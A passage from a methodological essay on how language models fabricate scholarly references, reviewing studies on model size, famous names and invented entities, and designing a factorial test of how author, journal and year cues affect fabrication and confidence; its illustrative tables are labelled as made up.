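Even if the true figure is well below 53%, GPT-4o may associate a little-known author with a topic without being able to produce the name when asked. This is another reason not to treat obscure papers as equivalent to invented ones.

### Model size and the size of a literature

The same paper can be familiar to one model and unknown to another. In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. The topics ranged from energy, which has 8.6 million works in the OpenAlex catalogue, to preventing school dropout in rural areas, which has 32. SourceVerify, an automated service, checked the 8,913 references the models produced, and a language model judged whether each was relevant. The researchers multiplied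 the two scores to get a quality score between 0 and 1.

One of the researchers co-founded SourceVerify, so his colleagues tested it without him. SourceVerify matched human reviewers on 94% of 301 ratings and never classified a fabricated reference as real.

Quality followed a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that flattens out near 0 and near 1. Smith and colleagues fitted it to 16 models of known size:

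quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

P is the number of parameters, or weights, in billions. S is the number of works on the topic in OpenAlex.

For a model with 70 billion parameters and the topic of climate change, which has about 1.22 million works, the sum in the brackets is 1.48 × 1.85 + 0.46 × 6.09 − 5.19, or about 0.34, which gives a predicted quality of 0.58. For biometric voter registration, with 171 works, the sum is −1.43 and the predicted quality is 0.19. Making a model ten times larger adds as much to the sum as making the literature on a topic about 1,600 times larger.

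The curve accounts for 60% of the variation in quality between combinations of model and topic, with 42 percentage points from model size and 18 from the size of the literature. That is too little to predict how a particular model will do. Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B are the same size and answered the same requests, but their average quality scores were 0.61 and 0.45, respectively. Rare topics may also lower quality partly because the requests are harder. If only 32 works exist on a topic, a request for ten relevant ones has few possible correct answers, however good the model's memory is.

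Larger models also recalled papers that were less famous. Among the real references that Llama 3.1 8B gave, the median paper had 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the 405B version. A paper with 1,000 citations might count as familiar when testing the larger model but obscure when testing the smaller one.

The smallest models were on the flat bottom of the curve, where they filled in templates instead of recalling papers. Llama 3.2 1B gave nine references for political science, and eight were the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different years. Qwen3 8B used only 62 first-author surnames in 236 references, and a "Smith" appeared under all 24 topics. Testing cues on a model like this could easily mislead, because if it produces the same stock details whoever the author is, adding Tarnbeck's name will have little effect, even though a larger model might respond to the name.

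### When the wrong answer is famous

In both experiments, models did better on subjects that appear more often in training text. The effect of a famous name that points towards a wrong answer is less clear. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* with 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. Each question describes a scientist in terms that fit both people, then adds a fact that rules one of them out. Their example describes a physicist who did not formulate the theory of special relativity and offers a choice between Enrico Fermi and Albert Einstein.

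The researchers tested four families of models, each at two levels of reasoning effort, and error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37%. They scored each scientist's fame from the page views, length and external links of the scientist's Wikipedia article. All eight set-ups made fewer errors when the wrong scientist was the more famous one, the opposite of what would be expected if models simply preferred famous names. For GPT-5.2 at high effort, the error rate was 8.2% when the wrong scientist was more famous and 13.5% otherwise. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at low effort, the rates were 17.4% and 34.2%.

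A likely reason is that the deciding fact rules out the wrong scientist, and a model knows more such facts about famous people. For example, it can eliminate Einstein because it knows what he did. But Hu and colleagues also asked about the deciding facts separately, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 at low effort still chose wrongly in 19% of the cases where it had answered both of those questions correctly. They attribute such errors to strong links between a person and a particular award, institution or field, which can outweigh the deciding fact.

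Abdallah and colleagues found that famous wrong answers can also make models less accurate. They wrote several versions of each multiple-choice question, with the same correct answer but different wrong options. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right 65.1% of the time when the wrong options were selected at random, and 58.7% when all three were more popular than the correct answer. Accuracy fell by a similar amount for Gemini 2.5 Pro and o1-mini. It did not fall for several small open models, and the researchers suggest that very famous options often fit a question badly and are easy to rule out. Every wrong option in the harder version was more popular than the right one, so their report that nearly all the errors went to a more popular option means little.

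Ni and colleagues found the same attraction in questions without answer options. Their models' wrong answers were usually people or places that were more popular than the correct answer but appeared less often alongside the subject of the question. For example, when a model gets a basketball player's birthplace wrong, it tends to name a big city.

### How fame could reduce errors and still invite fabrication

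A famous name can reduce a model's errors across all questions and still make the model more likely to invent an answer when it lacks the correct one. Some made-up figures illustrate this.

Suppose a model gets 100 questions about obscure researchers and 100 about famous ones, and may decline any of them. It knows the answers to 5 of the questions about obscure researchers, declines 57 of the other 95, and invents answers to 38. It knows the answers to 80 of the questions about famous researchers, declines 2 of the other 20, and invents answers to 18. The model invents fewer answers about famous researchers, but when it doesn't know the answer, it invents one 90% of the time for famous researchers and 40% of the time for obscure ones.

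Neither Zhong and colleagues nor Hu and colleagues could have detected the second effect, because their models had to answer every question. Hu and colleagues explicitly exclude open-ended fabrication and failures to abstain from their study. A test for this effect has to let the model decline to answer and vary how famous the name is, using only questions whose answers the model doesn't know.

Invented papers meet the second condition. The experimenter could ask what a nonexistent paper on lichen found, keeping its title and year fixed but attributing it to Tarnbeck, to a real but little-known ecologist or to a prominent one. If famous names make fabrication more likely, the model should decline least often for the prominent ecologist. However, as Hu and colleagues' result illustrates, a model that knows a researcher's work well may decline because it recognises that the paper is not theirs.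 The prominent ecologists should therefore have hundreds of publications, since a model is unlikely to have learnt the full list for any of them.

The effect should also appear with real entities, but testing this requires facts about both famous and obscure people that the model does not know. One wrong answer is weak evidence that the model does not know a fact, because models often fail to recall facts they have stored. A better test is to ask each question many times in different wordings and keep only the questions the model never answers correctly. A multiple-choice version can then remove facts that the model recognises but cannot produce, provided the model cannot pick the right answer from the options alone.

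### Assembling the test set

A test that adds an author's name to questions about papers needs separate estimates of the paper's prevalence and the author's, because famous researchers have written papers that almost nobody cites, and some heavily cited papers have otherwise unknown authors. Classifying papers as high or low on each measure gives four groups, which help to separate recall from familiarity. If the name aids recall, it should raise accuracy most for papers that the model has partly learnt, even when the author is obscure. If it acts through familiarity, a famous name should raise confidence even for papers that nobody cites.

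The group of heavily cited papers by obscure authors will be hard to fill. Fewer than 700 of Zhong and colleagues' 1.92 million papers had more than 2,048 citations, and a paper cited that often tends to make its authors known. An experimenter may have to accept a small group, or use a larger model and lower the threshold.

Experimenters should also search online for any surname they invent, such as Tarnbeck, in case a real Tarnbeck has published on lichen. The surname should be about as probable to the model, token by token, as the surnames of the little-known real authors. Otherwise the model might decline questions about Tarnbeck because the name is unusual, and the experimenter would wrongly conclude that the model can tell invented authors from obscure real ones.

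## Adding one cue at a time, and what published tests have found

After choosing the papers, the experimenter has to write questions that differ only in their cues. Each question can include or omit an author, a journal and a year, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 versions for each paper. Statisticians call this a factorial design. With 100 well-known, 100 obscure and 100 invented papers, the test has 2,400 prompts.

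### Eight versions of one question

For the invented lichen study, the shortest version might be "What was the main finding of the paper 'Lichen Spread on Slate Roofs'? If you don't know the paper, say so." The longest version adds "by Tarnbeck, published in the Journal of Ecology in 2014" after the title, and the other six contain one or two of these details. Each prompt needs a fresh session so that Tarnbeck's name isn't still in the conversation when the model gets a version without it.

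All eight versions include the paper's title. The title is itself a partial cue, but it is the same in every version, so it cannot explain a difference between them. Without it, a question about "the study of lichen on slate roofs" might fit several real papers, and the author's name would show which one the user meant. *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests ambiguous and unambiguous questions separately, giving a model one clue at a time. In its city-guessing game, many cities fit the early clues and later clues rule them out. Its quiz questions are hard but have one right answer from the start. A question that includes a paper's title is like the quiz questions, so a rise in confidence cannot come from working out which paper the user meant.

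The disadvantage is that a title alone may be enough to make a model fabricate. If the model fabricates findings for 95 of the 100 invented papers when given only their titles, adding cues can raise the rate by at most five percentage points. A trial run with a few dozen papers would show whether this happens, and if it does, the experimenter could replace the titles with descriptions.

Every version also has to give the model permission to decline. Zhong and colleagues, whose prompt required a list of authors, recommend testing how many errors on little-cited papers would become abstentions if models could answer "unknown". But if a model with this permission declines all the questions about invented papers at every cue level, the experimenter learns only that the cues were too weak to overcome the instruction.

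The table gives made-up results for the 100 invented papers, to show how to read such a test.

| Details added to the title | Papers with a fabricated finding |
|---|---|
| None | 20 |
| Year | 24 |
| Journal | 26 |
| Journal and year | 32 |
| Author | 40 |
| Author and year | 46 |
| Author and journal | 50 |
| Author, journal and year | 70 |

Four pairs of rows differ only in whether the author is named. The average effect of the author's name is the mean of the four differences:

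[(40 − 20) + (46 − 24) + (50 − 26) + (70 − 32)] / 4 = 26 points

The same calculation gives 12 points for the journal and 9 for the year. These are averages, and the effect of one cue depends on which others are present (an interaction). The year adds 20 points when the question already names both the author and the journal, but 4 to 6 otherwise. In this example, a complete reference has a much stronger effect than the separate effects of its parts would suggest.

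An experimenter could use half as many prompts by adding the cues in a fixed order, first the author, then the journal, then the year. The results would be 20, 40, 50 and 70, so the year would appear to matter as much as the author. Only the full set of versions shows that the year has little effect by itself.

The three cues may have different effects. *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) examined 68 generated references that were partly correct. Titles and first authors were more often right for papers with more citations (correlations of 0.60 and 0.50), but the accuracy of the year had almost no correlation with citations (0.04). The paper concludes that models rarely remember a particular paper's publication year and instead produce a plausible one. If so, giving the year may do little to help a model recall a paper, even though it makes the question look more precise.

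### Keeping everything else the same

The invented papers should resemble the obscure real ones as closely as possible. The simplest way to do this is to pair each invented paper with an obscure real one and give it the same journal and year, so that only the title and author are new. Zyskind (2026), in *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, built pairs in a similar way, by taking questions that published papers had answered and replacing each real entity with an invented one whose name returned no results in scholarly or general web searches.

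The wording of a request also matters. *Refusing the Impossible* tested 17 models on requests for nonexistent software and other impossible tasks, using ten ways of framing a request. The models fabricated answers to 64% of the requests framed as examples for internal documentation, but to only 43% of those framed as coming from someone learning a programming language. A change of tone does not always matter, though. When Zhong and colleagues gave DeepSeek-R1 an emotional or an authoritative version of their prompt, the correlation between citations and errors hardly changed, although the overall error rate could still have changed.

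A test with a single template might measure a quirk of that template. With ten templates, each could be used for ten papers in every group. All eight versions of a question about one paper must use the same template, because otherwise a difference between versions could come from the template's wording.

### Controls for length, fame and consistency

A question with three cues is longer than one with none, and length alone might affect the answer. To check this, the experimenter can add a clause to the question without cues that is about as long as the cues but identifies nothing, such as "which I am asking about from my kitchen table this morning". If this raises fabrication as much as the real cues do, the identifying details did not cause the increase. The clause should not hint that the paper exists, as "which my neighbour was reading on Tuesday" would.

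Zhang and colleagues used a control of this kind, replacing the useful clue with a question about whether this was a valid hint and the answer "yes." In the city game, this uninformative exchange raised one measure of confidence by 12 points in Llama 3.1 8B and 15 points in Qwen2.5 72B, although other measures barely changed or fell. Without the control, those increases would have looked like a response to information.

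Replacing an unknown author with a famous one, as described earlier, is another control. Some evidence suggests that fame matters here. Zhao and colleagues, who estimated the number of invented citations in research papers, also looked at the real references in papers that contained invented ones. These favoured productive and highly cited authors more than the references in comparable papers did, probably because chatbots suggested many of the real references too. But people who rely on chatbots for references may themselves prefer famous authors. An experiment that changes only the name would avoid this problem.

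The experimenter can also make the cues contradict each other. The *Journal of Ecology* first appeared in 1913, so it cannot have published a paper in 1893. If a model invents findings as readily for an 1893 paper as for a 2014 one, it is probably not using the cues to judge whether the paper could exist. With a real paper, the experimenter can name the wrong journal. A model that has memorized the paper could still give the right finding and might correct the journal, whereas a model guessing from the cues would probably shift its answer towards the wrong journal's subject.

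*ERBench* (2024) includes questions about whether a given author published a book in a given month, such as whether Paul Hodge published one in October 1984. A wrong date makes the combination false even though the author is real. These questions supply the author and the date together, so they do not show what each cue contributes, but they could be adapted to do so.

One extra version per paper for each of the three controls would add 900 prompts, for a total of 3,300.

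### Comparing each paper with itself

Asking about some papers with an author's name and about different papers without one is a poor way to test the cue, because questions differ a great deal in how readily they provoke fabrication. *Refusing the Impossible* found that the prompt explained 34% of the variation in outcomes, while the choice of model explained 15%. Of the 270 impossible requests, 33 led at least 16 of the 17 models to fabricate, and 10 led none to do so. Chance differences between two groups of papers could easily be larger than the effect of the cue.

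Testing the same papers with and without the author's name measures the name's effect more precisely than testing different papers. Suppose a model fabricates findings for 40 of 100 papers without the name, and for 50 of 100 different papers with it. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is about −4 to 24 points, so the name may have had no effect. Now suppose the same 100 papers appear in both conditions, and the model fabricates findings for 37 papers either way, for 13 only with the name, and for 3 only without it. The totals are still 40 and 50, but the interval is now about 2 to 18 points, because the 37 papers with fabricated findings in both conditions and the 47 with none in either no longer add noise.

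The framing tests in *Refusing the Impossible* lacked this advantage because each request appeared in only one frame. The documentation frame had 23 requests, and the two frames that posed a casual or a learner's question had 62. The difference between them was 21 points, but its 95% interval ran from 8 to 34. Putting every request in every frame would probably have given a narrower interval from the same number of answers.

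The eight answers about one paper are not independent, so the experimenter should estimate uncertainty by resampling whole papers, keeping each paper's eight answers together. Asking each question several times also helps, because a model may decline once and fabricate the next time. With ten answers per prompt, the main test produces 24,000 answers for each model.

The results for one model may not apply to another. In *Target-Aware Curation of Hallucination Stress Tests for Large Language Models*, Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to rewrite questions repeatedly until a chosen model answered them badly, then gave 200 of the rewritten prompts to five models. The average severity of the errors was similar in all five, but the scores for individual prompts were almost unrelated, with correlations between 0.04 and 0.19. Some requests in *Refusing the Impossible* did fool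 nearly every model, but the requests in that study varied widely in difficulty, from misspelled names to fictional packages. Lee and colleagues kept only the most damaging version of each prompt they found, which left less variation in difficulty for the models to share.

An experimenter should therefore not choose papers on the basis that one model fabricated answers about them. The rewritten prompts also don't show which change made the answers worse, because a single rewrite could remove an instruction to abstain, ask for details missing from the source text, and add irrelevant material.

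### Restricting the date

A non-exhaustive literature search found no experiment that adds an author, venue or date to otherwise identical questions and measures how often models invent the answer. The closest work on dates restricts when a reference may have been published.

Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026), in *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, wrote 144 questions about the evidence for various claims, in fields from software engineering to the humanities. The models had to answer with a paragraph and a list of references, without search. In the basic prompt, the researchers asked for five references. In a second version, they required the references to fall within a range of years. In a third, they asked for a survey with eight references, and in a fourth, they told the model not to claim access to memorised training documents. The last version combined all these demands.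 Four models produced 17,443 references.

A program looked for each reference in two scholarly databases and scored the closest match:

score = 0.60 × title + 0.20 × authors + 0.15 × year + 0.05 × venue

Each component runs from 0 to 1. References with a score of at least 0.85 counted as existing, those below 0.60 as fabricated, and the rest as unresolved. The researchers checked 100 references by hand and found that 16 of the 35 unresolved ones were fabricated, so the reported fabrication rates are probably too low.

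| Model | Existing, basic prompt | Existing, with a range of years |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 38% | 12% |
| GPT-4o | 24% | 2% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 9% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7% | 1% |

At most 2.6% of the models' references were dated outside the permitted years. A check on format and dates would therefore have passed nearly all of them, including the many that did not exist.

A model could comply by putting a recent date on an older real paper. With no other errors, that reference would score exactly 0.85, just enough to count as existing, but any other error would make it unresolved. This could account for only a small part of the fall, because the share of references classed as fabricated also rose, from 16% to 35% for Claude Sonnet and from 28% to 45% for GPT-4o. A real paper with a false date would normally score well above the 0.60 limit for that class.

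The more serious problem is that every date range ended in 2025, and the typical range covered five years. Recent papers have had less time to be mentioned in training text, and some may have appeared after training ended. The fall in the share of existing references therefore mixes the effect of the date restriction with the effect of asking about papers the models are less likely to know. Testing ranges of the same length that end in 1995 or 2010 would help separate the two effects. If the share fell just as far, the restriction itself would be the likelier cause.

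*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026) provides some evidence that recency matters. Naser asked ten models for either "recent and influential" or "seminal and foundational" references on the same subjects. The rate of untraceable references was 74% for recent work and 55% for foundational work, and all ten models did worse on recent work, by 12 to 24 points. Both rates are hard to reconcile with the study's overall results, in which nine of the ten models have rates below 50%, so the direction of the difference is more reliable than its size. Seminal papers are also famous, so the two requests differ in prevalence as well as date.

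Naser also gave the models the same topics without asking for references. None of the 3,030 replies contained a formal citation that his program could detect. People who want to measure invented references therefore have to ask for references, so their results partly reflect how they ask.

The other demands in Zhao, Tang and Qian's experiment had weaker or less consistent effects. The survey prompt raised Claude Sonnet's share of existing references from 38% to 47%, but cut Qwen's from 9% to 2%. A model may fill the extra places in the list with real papers if it remembers enough of them, and otherwise invent more references. The instruction about training documents made no clear difference to Claude Sonnet or Qwen, and slightly lowered the share for the other two models.

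Their results also show the value of testing every combination. If the effects added up, about 18% of Claude Sonnet's references should have existed when the prompt made all three demands, but 11% did. Perhaps the survey format helps only when the model can draw on older papers. The experiment cannot show which demands interacted, because it tested them alone and all together but not in pairs.

The experiment usefully tested each claim under all five conditions, but it used only one wording per condition. It also gave models no explicit way to decline, and they supplied close to the requested number of references even when hardly any were real. Most importantly, a range of years limits which papers are acceptable answers, whereas a partial cue in the strict sense, such as the year in a question about Tarnbeck, helps to identify a paper the user already has in mind.

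### Narrowing the topic

Specialised requests, like requests with added cues, are more specific than general questions. Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, asked GPT-4o for six literature reviews, two on each of three mental disorders. For each disorder, one review was a general overview and the other covered digital treatments such as apps. The researchers then searched for all 176 references by hand.

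GPT-4o fabricated 6% of the references on major depressive disorder, 28% on binge eating disorder and 29% on body dysmorphic disorder. This is consistent with models fabricating less on topics that have been written about more, since depression has a far larger literature. There are more than 100 clinical trials of digital treatments for depression, about a dozen for binge eating disorder and even fewer for body dysmorphic disorder.

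The effect of specialisation was much less clear. For binge eating disorder, GPT-4o fabricated 11 of 24 references (46%) in the specialised review and 6 of 36 (17%) in the general one. For body dysmorphic disorder, the specialised review had the lower rate, 24% against 32%, though this difference could easily be due to chance. Across all three disorders, the rates were 24% for specialised reviews and 17% for general ones, a difference that was not statistically significant.

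Even the result for binge eating disorder is weaker than it looks, because the statistical test treated the references as independent when all 24 in the specialised review came from a single answer. The fabrication rate might have varied considerably if GPT-4o had written that review ten times. In effect, the experiment has six observations, one for each combination of disorder and type of review.

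*ChatGPT as Research Scientist* (2024) reports that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 fabricated more references as topics narrowed, but fabricated fewer on the narrowest topics.

Narrowing a topic changes the question. A request for studies of apps for binge eating disorder has fewer correct answers than a request for studies of the disorder, and the model may have learned fewer of them. Adding Tarnbeck's name to a question about his paper, by contrast, leaves the correct answer unchanged. Linardon and colleagues' results are therefore better evidence about prevalence than about cues.

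### Names that do not exist

Tests with invented names come closer to the Tarnbeck case. *Refusing the Impossible* reports that the models that fabricated answers to 94% of requests about fictional npm packages did so for only 14% of requests that misspelled the name of a real package.

When asked about dotenv-vault-lite, one of the fictional packages, 16 of the 17 models fabricated an answer. DeepSeek-V3.2, the largest model in the test, gave installation commands, a list of options and a security tip. The name combines terms that programmers would recognise, so it could plausibly belong to a real package. A misspelling instead resembles one specific name that probably appeared many times in the model's training data.

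A model can correct a misspelled package name by using the real package, which the researchers counted as correct. A fictional package has no such obvious replacement, so the model has to detect that the package doesn't exist. Because of this difference, the results don't by themselves show that models accept plausible names and reject odd ones. A fairer comparison would use fictional names that vary in plausibility but don't resemble any real package.

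The rate also depended on the programming language. It was 87% for invented Rust packages and 63% for invented Python packages, both between the rates for npm and Java. npm has so many small packages that any new name may seem believable, in which case the package ecosystem is itself a cue. But the researchers wrote different names for each language, and some sets may have been more convincing than others.

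Larger models were much better at recognising tasks that are impossible in theory. The fabrication rate on these fell from 84% in the smallest models to 32% in the largest. For plausible but nonexistent packages and software features, it fell only from 88% to 61%. A model can work out from general principles that a task is impossible, but it can't use them to tell whether a package called dotenv-vault-lite or a paper by Tarnbeck exists.

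The researchers also included 91 requests that models could fulfil. They made most of these by changing a small part of an impossible request, such as replacing a fictional package with a real one. The 17 models wrongly refused only one of 1,547 such requests. Without this control, a model that refused everything would have had a perfect score. The test of cues includes the well-known papers for the same reason.

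In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) compared two ways of inventing names. For animals, plants, bacteria and medicines, they mixed words from real names, producing for example the animal *Penapis lusitanica*, and checked the results against the source databases. For businesses, events and products, they had language models invent names, then looked them up with a search engine. Models often recognise names they invented, so two models proposed the names and a third combined them. The questions came in ten wordings, such as "Can you describe the...?", and another language model judged whether each reply treated the thing as real.

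| Model | Accepted recombined names | Accepted brainstormed names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 66% | 19% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 61% | 21% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 60% | 13% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 48% | 11% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 11% | 2% |

All five models accepted the recombined names far more often than the brainstormed ones. If familiar words make a name more believable, a famous surname attached to an invented paper might have a similar effect. However, the recombined names were for species and medicines, while the brainstormed ones were for things like restaurants and headphones. Models may accept an invented insect more readily because so many real insects are obscure. Using both methods to generate species names would test whether the familiar words matter.

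These models are from 2024 and their exact rates are out of date, but the results illustrate a problem that any such test faces. Llama 3.1 405B seems the most reliable in the table, yet it refused to answer 57% of a separate set of questions based on Wikipedia articles, while GPT-4o refused only 4%. A model may therefore fabricate less about invented names because it is generally reluctant to answer, rather than because it can recognise that they do not exist.

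In these comparisons, the researchers never varied the details around a fixed invented name. A simple extension would be to ask about *Penapis lusitanica* with and without the name of the zoologist who supposedly described it and the year they did so. Biologists often give both after a species name, so the longer question would look natural.

### Changing one part of a question

Some experiments add or replace a single piece of information, but they don't measure fabrication. *Does an LLM Need the Citation Sentence?* (2026) gives models different kinds of information about a citation, such as the abstracts or the author lists, and asks them to classify why one paper cites the other. The paper suggests that author lists mostly allow models to guess from surface features of the names, because few of the cited papers are famous enough for a model to have learnt who wrote them. The experiment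 is close to the eight-version design, but a model choosing from a fixed set of categories has no opportunity to invent a finding.

*GRACE* (2025), another related test, compares people and models on quiz questions that reveal one clue at a time. It reports that extra clues made people more willing to commit to correct answers but made models less willing. Clues in a quiz describe the answer itself, however, so a model could reasonably respond to them differently than to partial cues.

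Zyskind's experiments are the most useful guide to how current models might behave. He asked six of them, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, whether anyone had already studied a particular research question. In one experiment, he gave each model four related papers and a question nobody had answered, then replaced the most closely related paper with one that only shared its topic. The share of answers that hedged about whether the question was still open fell from 61% to 33%. The question and the other three papers stayed the same, so the replaced paper must account for most of the change.

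The same models answered quite differently when they had to choose between yes and no. On 40 questions from newly accepted conference papers, GPT-6 Astra correctly judged 98% to be unstudied when forced to choose, but said so plainly in only 8% of its ordinary answers. Jung and Gonen found a similar gap between denying that an invented entity exists and answering questions about it. Both gaps are a reason to ask about existence in a separate session.

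The effect of replacing the closest paper also depended on whether the model could name that paper without help, which Zyskind checked for each model. Replacing the paper reduced hedging by 47 points when the model could not name it, but by only 14 points when it could, apparently because the model still drew on its memory of the paper. An author's name might likewise have little effect on questions about papers a model knows well and a larger effect on questions about papers it barely knows. Comparing results for the well-known and obscure papers across the eight versions would test this.

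## Measuring confidence as cues are added

Counting fabricated findings across the eight versions of a question shows how often a model invents an answer, but not how confident it is when it does. Added cues can improve recall, which may justify higher confidence, so the experimenter has to compare confidence with accuracy at each cue level.

### Confidence against accuracy

Suppose a model answers questions about 100 real papers, first with no cues and then with an author, a journal and a year. The results in the table are made up, and for simplicity the model has only two levels of confidence in each condition.

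| | No cues | Three cues |
|---|---|---|
| Less confident answers | 50 at 0.20, 10 of them right | 50 at 0.60, 15 of them right |
| More confident answers | 50 at 0.60, 20 of them right | 50 at 0.90, 30 of them right |
| Mean confidence | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| Accuracy | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Overconfidence gap | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Expected calibration error | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| AUROC | 0.62 | 0.65 |

The cues raised mean confidence by 35 points and accuracy by 15. The overconfidence gap, which is mean confidence minus accuracy, therefore grew from 10 points to 30.

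The gap can hide errors that cancel out. If a model is right on 40% of the answers it gives with 0.20 confidence, and on 40% of an equal number it gives with 0.60, its gap is zero even though both levels of confidence are wrong. Expected calibration error (ECE) avoids this by sorting the answers into bins by confidence, usually ten, and measuring each bin separately:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

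Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total. With three cues, confidence and accuracy differ by 0.30 in both groups of answers in the table, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.30. The ECE does not show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident, so the gap is still worth reporting.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance. In the table, AUROC improves slightly while the overconfidence gap triples. This can happen because AUROC depends only on how the answers rank by confidence, so a cue could add 20 points of confidence to every answer without changing AUROC.

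For invented papers, accuracy is zero at every cue level, so the gap between confidence and accuracy and the ECE both equal mean confidence. AUROC is undefined because there are no correct answers. If three cues raise a model's confidence in Tarnbeck's growth rates from 0.20 to 0.50, the model is then overconfident by the full 0.50.

The experimenter has to ask how likely it is that Tarnbeck's paper reported that lichen spreads faster on north-facing roofs, not how likely the claim is to be true. Lichen may really spread faster there, so a model could be justified in giving the claim itself a high probability. A model that cannot tell invented papers from obscure real ones might also reasonably give every finding a 3% chance of having been reported, so an excess of a few percentage points is not a serious fault.

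### Token probabilities

The most direct estimate of confidence comes from the probabilities the model gives to the tokens of its answer. Ni and colleagues, who tested questions about films, songs and basketball players, took the mean of these probabilities. The mean can be high even when a model is guessing, because the later tokens of a name can be easy to predict from the first. If the three tokens of a surname have probabilities of 0.3, 0.9 and 0.9, the mean is 0.70, but the probability of the whole name is 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.24.

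Adding cues can also inflate the measured confidence, because models often repeat details of the question in their answers. Suppose a model states a finding in ten tokens with a mean probability of 0.50. If it introduces the same finding with 15 tokens copied from the question, such as Tarnbeck's name and the journal title, and those tokens have a mean probability of 0.98, the mean for the whole answer rises by 29 points to 0.79, even though the finding is the same guess. The experimenter should score only the tokens that state the finding, or ask for a very short answer such as a number.

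Entropy takes account of every token the model might have chosen at a given position:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Entropy is 0 bits when one token has all the probability and 2 bits when four tokens share it equally. Copied tokens also distort average entropy by making it too low. Both measures require the model's probabilities, which recent reasoning models often do not provide, as *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* points out.

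Even a correctly computed token probability can be high for a wrong answer. In *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2026) used the average token log-probability to separate right answers from wrong ones in three open models. The AUROC was 0.77 to 0.81 on trivia questions but only 0.55 to 0.60 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed around common misconceptions. A misconception may appear so often in training text that a model gives it a high probability.

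### Agreement among repeated answers

Repeated sampling measures confidence without access to token probabilities. The experimenter asks the same question ten or more times, groups the answers that mean the same thing, and treats a large group as a sign of confidence. Semantic entropy, a common summary of the groups, is zero when every answer has the same meaning and rises as the answers spread over more meanings.

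Semantic entropy fails when a model keeps giving the same wrong answer. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) call an error self-consistent if 15 sampled answers all mean the same as the answer the model gives when it always picks the most probable token. In four open models, semantic entropy separated right answers from other errors with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92. For self-consistent errors, the AUROC was 0.36 to 0.54.

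Part of that drop follows from the definition, because answers that all agree have a semantic entropy of zero. But token probabilities were also less useful for detecting self-consistent errors, with an AUROC of 0.46 to 0.63, compared with 0.65 to 0.86 for inconsistent errors. Larger models made fewer inconsistent errors but no fewer self-consistent ones.

Adding a cue could make a model repeat one wrong answer instead of giving several different ones. Given only the title of Tarnbeck's paper, a model might attribute the spread of lichen to shade in one answer, air pollution in another and the pitch of the roof in a third. If adding the journal's name, *Journal of Ecology*, leads it to choose shade every time, its answers become more consistent even though the name doesn't reveal what the paper found. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) found a similar weakness in several common methods of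 detecting errors. Across 16 models, the methods' scores were much better at distinguishing answers that stayed the same under different prompts from answers that changed than at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

### Stated confidence

An experimenter can also ask the model how confident it is. A prompt in *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) asks for a best guess and the probability, from 0 to 1, that the guess is correct. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) shows the model its earlier answer and offers ten confidence phrases, from "No chance" to "Almost certain".

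Stated confidence tends to be much too high. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) tested models on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. The models' mean stated confidence was 60 to 78 points above their accuracy, and 25 to 60 points above the confidence implied by their token probabilities. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), the stated confidence of models with 3 to 9 billion parameters is near the maximum more than 90% of the time. If a model's stated confidence is already 95% without any cues, it has almost no room to rise, and an experimenter could wrongly conclude that cues have no effect.

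The wording of the prompt also affects stated confidence. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 30 models' stated confidence with estimates from their token probabilities and repeated answers. Stated confidence was only weakly associated with these estimates on individual questions, and cues about attitude in the prompt inflated it without making it agree better with them. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) reports that stated confidence depends on which answer a model has committed to, but very little on whether that answer is correct.

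A partial cue could raise a model's stated confidence either by changing its answer or by changing how it rates the same answer. To separate these effects, the experimenter can take an answer the model gave without cues and ask the model in two fresh sessions how likely that answer is to be right, once with the cues in the question and once without them. Because the answer is the same in both sessions, any difference in the rating must come from the cues.

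### Questions the model declines

Refusals can distort all these estimates. As Mason and Anand point out, a model trained to decline produces "I don't know" with low entropy, so an automated analysis could count a refusal as a confident answer. Ten identical refusals would also look like perfect agreement.

If the experimenter leaves out refusals, new, tentative answers pull down the average, as mentioned earlier. Suppose a model fabricates findings for 20 invented papers without cues and for 70 with three cues, and its mean confidence is 0.50 both times. The unchanged mean could hide a rise from 0.50 to 0.70 on the original 20 papers if the 50 new ones averaged 0.42. The experimenter should therefore also compare confidence on just the papers for which the model gave a finding at both cue levels.

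Another option is to ask the model, in a separate session, for its best guess and the probability that the guess is correct, even if it is unsure. This gives a probability for every paper at every cue level, but it cannot replace the main test because it doesn't let the model decline to answer.

### Are models most confident when they fabricate?

Mason and Anand's finding that stated confidence is reversed, with fabrications rated above correct answers, involved five kinds of query:

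- common facts, such as the capital of France
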